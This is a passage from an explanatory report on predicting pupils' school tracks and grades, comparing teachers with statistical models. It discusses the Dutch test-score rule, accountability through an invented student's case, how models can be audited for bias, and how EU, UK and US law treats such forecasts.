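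Nearly half of the extra recommendations therefore went to pupils who did not finish the higher track. Ichino and colleagues suggest that primary teachers may worry too little about this because they don't bear the consequences when a pupil changes track at secondary school.

The researchers still think the rule is worthwhile, because a misplaced pupil suffers a temporary setback, while a pupil wrongly kept in a lower track may lose income for life. Even when they counted the two mistakes as equally bad, they found no significant evidence that the rule did more harm than good across all tracks, though this is weaker than showing that it did more good than harm. For pupils with a provisional HAVO recommendation, the rule did significantly worse once a misplacement was counted as more than about 0.3 times as bad as a missed opportunity. The researchers consider such weights implausibly high,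 but 0.3 does not seem extreme for a child who may spend a year or more in the wrong class.

The estimates for helpable pupils also assume that reaching the cutoff affects a child only through the teacher's recommendation. A good score might also make the child more confident or encourage her parents to press for a higher track later. The researchers tried other assumptions and got similar minimum figures.

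### Who gained from the Dutch rule

Ichino and colleagues compared pupils from different backgrounds within each of the three groups. They consider a process fair if, for example, helpable immigrant pupils are as likely to get a higher recommendation as other helpable pupils. At the cutoff, teachers raised recommendations more often for immigrant pupils than for others in all three groups. When the provisional recommendation was for a vocational track, teachers also raised it more often for pupils from poorer families than for those from richer ones. For academic tracks, Ichino and colleagues found no significant difference by family income.

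The researchers think that teachers had underrated these pupils and so learned more from their scores. This is good evidence that outside information can counteract a bias, but because it measures only the revisions, it does not show whether the final recommendations were fair or whether some teachers overcorrected. Among always-low pupils, teachers raised their recommendations more often for immigrant children, which also meant that more immigrant children were misplaced.

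Just below the cutoff, higher recommendations were rare exceptions, but among pupils with vocational recommendations, those from richer families got them slightly more often. Ichino and colleagues suspect these pupils' parents pushed for the exceptions. A clear rule can therefore help poorer families by making the outcome depend less on whether parents complain.

Teachers seldom raised a recommendation when doing so was optional. Between 4% and 20% of pupils at the cutoff got a higher recommendation, depending on the track and year. Since 2023–24, schools have had to raise a recommendation when a pupil's test result supports a higher one, unless they can explain why this would not be in the pupil's interest. *Monitor schooladvies en doorstroomtoets 2024-2025* (Vreeken, van Aarsen and van Eck, 2026) reports that schools raised 76% of eligible recommendations in the first year under the new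 rule, up from under 30%. The testing system changed at the same time, but the requirement to justify a refusal is probably the main reason for such a large increase.

Pupils of low socio-economic status gained most overall. In 2024–25, 38% of them scored above their provisional recommendation, compared with 14% of high-status pupils. After revisions, 28% of low-status pupils had a higher recommendation, compared with 20% of all pupils.

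These figures overstate how much more teachers underrated poorer pupils. Vreeken and colleagues found that among pupils with the same provisional recommendation, the differences between poorer and richer pupils were much smaller or disappeared. Poorer pupils more often start with a recommendation for a vocational track, where children of every background often do better on the test than their teacher expected. Richer pupils more often start with the highest recommendation, which nobody can exceed.

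Schools also raised the recommendations of 80% of eligible high-status pupils, compared with an average of 71%. That could be selective following, but part of the difference may have other causes, because schools in the largest cities raised far more recommendations than rural schools and the rate varied greatly with the provisional track. Teachers do not seem to hold back minority pupils in general. Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap (2026) reports that eligible pupils with origins outside Europe had their recommendations raised more often than other eligible pupils.

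The rule has done less for girls. Boys are more likely to get a recommendation for an academic track, and test results do not explain the difference. The difference was 3.7 percentage points in the provisional recommendations and 3.4 in the final ones. The first pupils under the new rule are only in their third year of secondary school, so it is too early to know how many of the extra recommendations were right.

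### Would the same rule work with a forecast?

A test score is a new measurement of what a child can do, and in the Dutch case the teacher had no part in marking it. A forecast draws on old records, most of which the teacher may already know and some of which may include her own or her colleagues' opinions. A model can still add useful information, such as how earlier pupils with similar records turned out. But the Dutch results do not show that teachers would respond to a forecast as they do to a test, or that they should.

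Even the Dutch comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing test scores. Pupils at the cutoff differed from those just below it because their teachers had to reconsider the recommendation and were allowed to raise it. Ichino and colleagues acknowledge that they could not make the ideal comparison, between teachers who see test scores and teachers who do not.

A school could still adopt the upward-only rule for a model's forecasts. In the invented example, the teacher would accept a forecast only if it was higher than her own. With the fair model, group A would average 62 and group B 60.5, so the gap would shrink from 3 marks to 1.5. With the biased model, group A would again average 62 but group B would average 58, so the gap would grow to 4 marks even though no student's forecast had fallen.

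The rule therefore protects individual students from a low forecast but leaves groups exposed to a biased model, which matters most when students compete for a fixed number of places. The rule also makes forecasts more optimistic overall, which would add to the existing over-optimism of A-level predictions in England. It suits decisions where a school can offer more places on a demanding course and let students move later if necessary.

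Schools could also follow the same order as the Dutch procedure, in which teachers record their own recommendation before they see the score. A teacher who records her forecast before seeing the model's cannot anchor on it. The school also gets a record of every change she makes afterwards, so over many classes it can check whether teachers raise their forecasts more readily for some groups of students than for others when the model predicts a higher grade.

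## Who answers for a wrong prediction

A record of teachers' changes to forecasts protects students only if somebody examines it and has to act on it. Accountability for a forecast has five parts: someone is responsible for it, that person can give reasons, the student can contest it, somebody finds the errors, and an error leads to a correction or remedy.

### One student, two forecasters

In an invented example, Nadia attends an English state school and will get an A* in chemistry, but her predicted grade is a B. The course she wants requires an A, so she applies elsewhere. In one version her teacher chose the B, and in the other a model produced it from her school records and the teacher entered it on her application.

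If the teacher chose the B, Nadia knows whom to ask about it. If a model produced it, a company chose the label and inputs, the school decided to use the product for university applications, and the teacher submitted the result. Each can blame the others, though a school that used FFT's estimates as predictions could hardly blame FFT, which already warns schools that its estimates are not predictions.

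The teacher can give reasons, such as a poor mock exam, but she may not mention, or even know, that she would have been more generous to another student with the same marks. The model's developer could give a more exact explanation, for example that a higher GCSE maths grade would have raised Nadia's forecast to an A. But learning that students with her GCSE grades usually get a B does not tell Nadia whether anyone has considered her work since then.

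Nadia could contest the teacher's forecast by doing well in another mock exam, although the teacher would be judging a complaint about herself. If a model used the wrong GCSE grade, the school could correct it and run the model again. But if the records are right and the model doesn't use recent work, her new mock result makes no difference unless someone can override the forecast. Norway's data-protection authority made a related objection to the International Baccalaureate's 2020 grades.

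Nadia's A* does not prove that either forecaster made an avoidable mistake. If a model gives 100 students a 10% chance of an A*, about ten of them should get one. Detecting bias requires results from many students. Suppose a forecaster underpredicts 30% of students in Nadia's group and 20% in another. An auditor would need about 290 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A teacher with 25 students a year, split evenly between the groups, would need 23 years to teach that many, while a model used by many schools could make predictions for that many in one summer.

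Once someone finds the bias, the school can review the teacher's later predictions, or the developer can correct the model for every school at once. Neither helps Nadia, who must apply again or hope that the course still has places in August. A quick way to contest the forecast before she applies would help her more than even the best audit afterwards.

### Why a model may be easier to investigate

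Kleinberg and colleagues argue in a 2019 paper on discrimination law that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. People accused of bias may lie, or may not know why they decided as they did. Statistics often cannot show whether bias was involved either. If an employer has hired ten people and 20 qualifications might be relevant, an investigator is unlikely to find two candidates who differ only in race. An investigator would face the same problem with a teacher who has a small class.

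Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish between the "trainer", a program that learns from past records, and the "screener", the model it produces to score new people. Once developers have chosen the past cases, the outcome to predict and the possible inputs, the trainer produces the screener mechanically from the data. Reading the screener's code will not generally reveal how it treats people, but an investigator can examine the developers' choices and run the program.

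In Nadia's case, an investigator could change one detail of her record and see whether the forecast changes. The investigator could also retrain the model with different choices. Suppose forecasts for Nadia's group average 4 marks lower than those for other students. Training the model to predict blind exam marks instead of teachers' grades narrows the gap to 2 marks, and also removing behaviour records narrows it to 1. If the groups' blind exam results also differ by 1 mark, the investigator can attribute 2 marks of the original gap to the use of teachers' grades and 1 to the behaviour records. The remaining mark reflects the difference in exam results, whatever its cause. The exact split may depend on which change the investigator makes first, but no investigator could run such a test on a teacher.

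A test that changes only Nadia's ethnicity could still miss a bias that works through her school or neighbourhood. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that people can reintroduce bias by overriding a model's scores, though good records would show where they did so.

Their argument depends on developers storing every component of the system, including the training data, and letting others examine it. Otherwise, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Some systems also retrain so often that no earlier version survives. A school that used a commercial chatbot to predict grades could have this problem if the company replaced the model before anyone investigated.

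### Whether anyone can and does investigate

Perdomo and his co-authors evaluated Wisconsin's dropout scores, showing that outsiders can audit a model when they have the data. But their evaluation appeared in 2023, eleven years after the system began, when the first students to receive scores were long past school age.

Nevada could calculate its risk score's error rates for each group without knowing the vendor's secret weights, but it could not easily trace a difference between groups to a particular input or test a version that predicted a different outcome. A state or school can avoid this problem by requiring access in the contract, which is much easier before it has bought the product.

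The weakest assumption is that somebody will check these systems for bias. Knox found that no American state requires districts to test AI tools for bias before buying them, which suggests that many schools will not do so. A school or agency that chose a system also has little incentive to publish evidence that it chose badly.

Privacy law can make it harder to get the group data an audit needs. EU law specially protects data on ethnic origin and health, but not on sex or family income. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, allows developers and schools to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as anonymised records, would not work.

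Two of the conditions could hinder an independent audit. No other party is allowed access to the protected data, so a school relying on this permission could not give the data to a researcher, although other legal grounds for research may exist. The school or developer must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects students' privacy but conflicts with the permanent records that Kleinberg and colleagues want. The new provision also does not oblige schools to look for bias.

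### Which forecasts EU law treats as high-risk

The AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems, which remain legal. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current list for education. It covers systems intended to:

- decide admission or assign people to institutions
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when schools use the results to steer learning
- assess what level of education someone will receive or be able to enter
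- detect cheating in tests.

A model that helps to choose a child's secondary-school track fits this list, but an early-warning system may not. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit the second category to evaluations that count towards a final grade or a similar decision, and exclude learning-analytics platforms that track progress and give teachers insights. On this reading, a dropout score would probably fall outside the rules if a school used it only to offer tutoring, but not if the school used it to put students in an easier course.

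A predicted grade is harder to classify because it forecasts a result instead of evaluating one, and the school that produces it does not decide who gets into university. But the guidelines also cover systems intended to assist admission decisions, so there is a good case that they cover a model sold for university applications.

The European Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026. The draft is not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, so the narrow reading of "evaluate learning outcomes" could still change.

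Developers can claim an exemption for some systems on the high-risk list, such as those that only organise application files, but not for systems that profile people. Profiling includes using personal data to predict how someone will perform, so almost any model that forecasts an individual student's grades does it. But profiling alone does not put a system on the list, so a dropout score used only for tutoring could profile every student and still fall outside the high-risk rules.

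The European Commission is more lenient towards tools that check teachers' grading. Its *Education and vocational training* gives the example of a program that compares an instructor's grades with her earlier ones and flags anomalies for a person to review. The program counts as exempt because it does not replace the instructor's judgement. Such a tool could catch a teacher who suddenly became harsh towards a group of students, but would miss one who had always underrated them.

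### Duties that begin in December 2027

Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Schools that use one will have to assign competent staff to that oversight, keep the system's logs and tell students when it helps make decisions about them. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, explains that public authorities must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system.

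The European Parliament and Council postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If a state school counts as a public authority, it could adopt a model in autumn 2027 and use it to advise on secondary-school tracks for almost three years before the duties apply.

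Students will also have a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 86*, someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation using it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The postponement does not cover this article, but it does cover the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful that a student could rely on the right before December 2027.

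Even then, the right would fit Nadia's case badly if she lived in the EU, because her school used the model but a university would decide whether to admit her. The university could truthfully say it had not used AI, and the school could say it had not made the admission decision. AlgoSoc argues more broadly that the right may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with a similar right in data-protection law.

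### What a teacher's signature changes

Having a teacher sign off on predictions does not take a model out of the AI Act's high-risk category. According to the European Commission, the category depends on the system's intended purpose, and a developer cannot avoid the rules by adding a requirement for human involvement. Under the draft guidelines, teachers should be able to override a model that recommends course levels, but the model is still high-risk because it could misplace students.

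The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026) describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. The ban does not apply if a teacher genuinely reviews the predicted grade and makes the decision herself.

A signature given without any real review should not have the same effect. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders used to decide on loans. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a school that passed on a model's grades unchanged might be making automated decisions if universities relied heavily on those grades, though the argument would be weaker if universities also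 weighed essays and interviews.

The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR to make automated decisions easier. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a compromise draft among member states dropped the change, and the AI amendments that became law in July 2026 did not alter this part of the GDPR.

The UK has already relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has allowed organisations to make significant decisions by purely automated means in most circumstances, provided that they tell the person about the decision and let her make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use ethnicity or health data. These could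 affect tools like England's NEET indicator, which takes account of mental health needs, if a council let the score alone decide something significant.

The safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act does not define this precisely, but anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The government can add detail through regulations. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, advises that human review be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

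If Nadia's teacher approved 25 forecasts in two minutes, there was probably no meaningful human involvement. Nadia would then have a right to human intervention if a predicted grade counts as a significant decision, which is debatable. But if the teacher spent ten minutes on Nadia's record and still kept the B, these safeguards would not apply, and Nadia would have to rely mainly on the school's complaints procedure. The law treats human review as a protection in itself, yet in the Greek marking experiment, teachers often left much of a machine's error uncorrected even when they had a checklist.

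British equality law applies whether a teacher or a model makes the forecast. It prohibits schools from discriminating by race, sex or disability, including through a rule that applies to everyone but puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. But it does not protect students from discrimination by family income, so it does little for high achievers whose forecasts are too low because their families are poor.

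### Civil rights and student records in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU AI Act's rules for education. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all public schools and most colleges. It covers both a teacher's judgement and a model's score, whether or not anyone has signed off on the score.

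American law distinguishes between treating people differently because of their race and disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that harms one group without good reason. Biased training data would usually produce disparate impact. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue over it under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations.

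A family could still sue over intentional discrimination, but would struggle to prove it if nobody meant the model to be unfair. A developer who used race as an input to correct biased grades would be treating students differently by race, which courts examine very strictly. The law may therefore discourage this correction more than the bias itself.

Some civil-rights advocates would avoid the problem by scoring schools instead of students. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Markup that aggregate data, where it serves the purpose, could help protect civil rights, fairness and privacy together. Perdomo's results suggest this could work for allocating help in Wisconsin, but school-level scores could not give a university Nadia's predicted grade.

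The main US student-records law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, gives parents, and students once they turn 18 or enter college, the right to inspect education records and request corrections. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing and, if that fails, add a statement to the record. If Nadia were in the United States, she could use this law to fix a wrongly recorded absence that had lowered her score, but not to argue that a correctly recorded grade should have been higher. The vendor's weights are unlikely to count as part of her record. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that individuals cannot sue to enforce FERPA.

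FERPA is less of an obstacle to auditors. Schools can release student records without consent after removing anything that could identify a student, though this is hard to do for very small groups. An auditor could also work inside the school system and publish only the error rates.

### What a checkable system would publish

The UK government requires central departments to publish standard records of many of the algorithmic tools they use, but this requirement does not cover schools. A school, or the company that supplies its forecasting model, could publish five things about the model, and most of them have precedents.

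1. The label, including who awarded it. FFT tells schools that its estimates show what similar pupils achieved in past GCSE exams. A model that predicts teachers' grades should be described as such, because a parent might otherwise take it for an objective check on teachers.
2. The inputs, with a note of which ones depend on a teacher's opinion. A list alone would not explain Nadia's B, so the school should also be able to show which changes to her record would have altered it.
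3. Error rates by group, with the number of students behind each figure. These should include underprediction among high achievers as well as false alarms and missed cases. Ofqual's 2020 results by sex, ethnicity and free school meals are a partial precedent.
4. Overrides, including how often teachers raised or lowered forecasts for each group and whether the changes brought them closer to the results. Dutch researchers already publish how often schools raise track recommendations for richer and poorer pupils.
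5. A route of appeal, with a named person who decides, a deadline and a list of acceptable evidence. Baden-Württemberg's further aptitude test for the academic track serves a similar purpose.

Schools could publish most of this for teachers' own predictions too, pooling several years and subjects so that the figures covered enough students and did not expose individual teachers. Without those figures, a school that audited its model could not tell whether its teachers were any fairer.

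An appeal would help Nadia only if the school decided it before her application deadline and considered evidence that had not already been used to produce the B. A new mock exam, marked at another school by someone who did not know her name, would meet both conditions.
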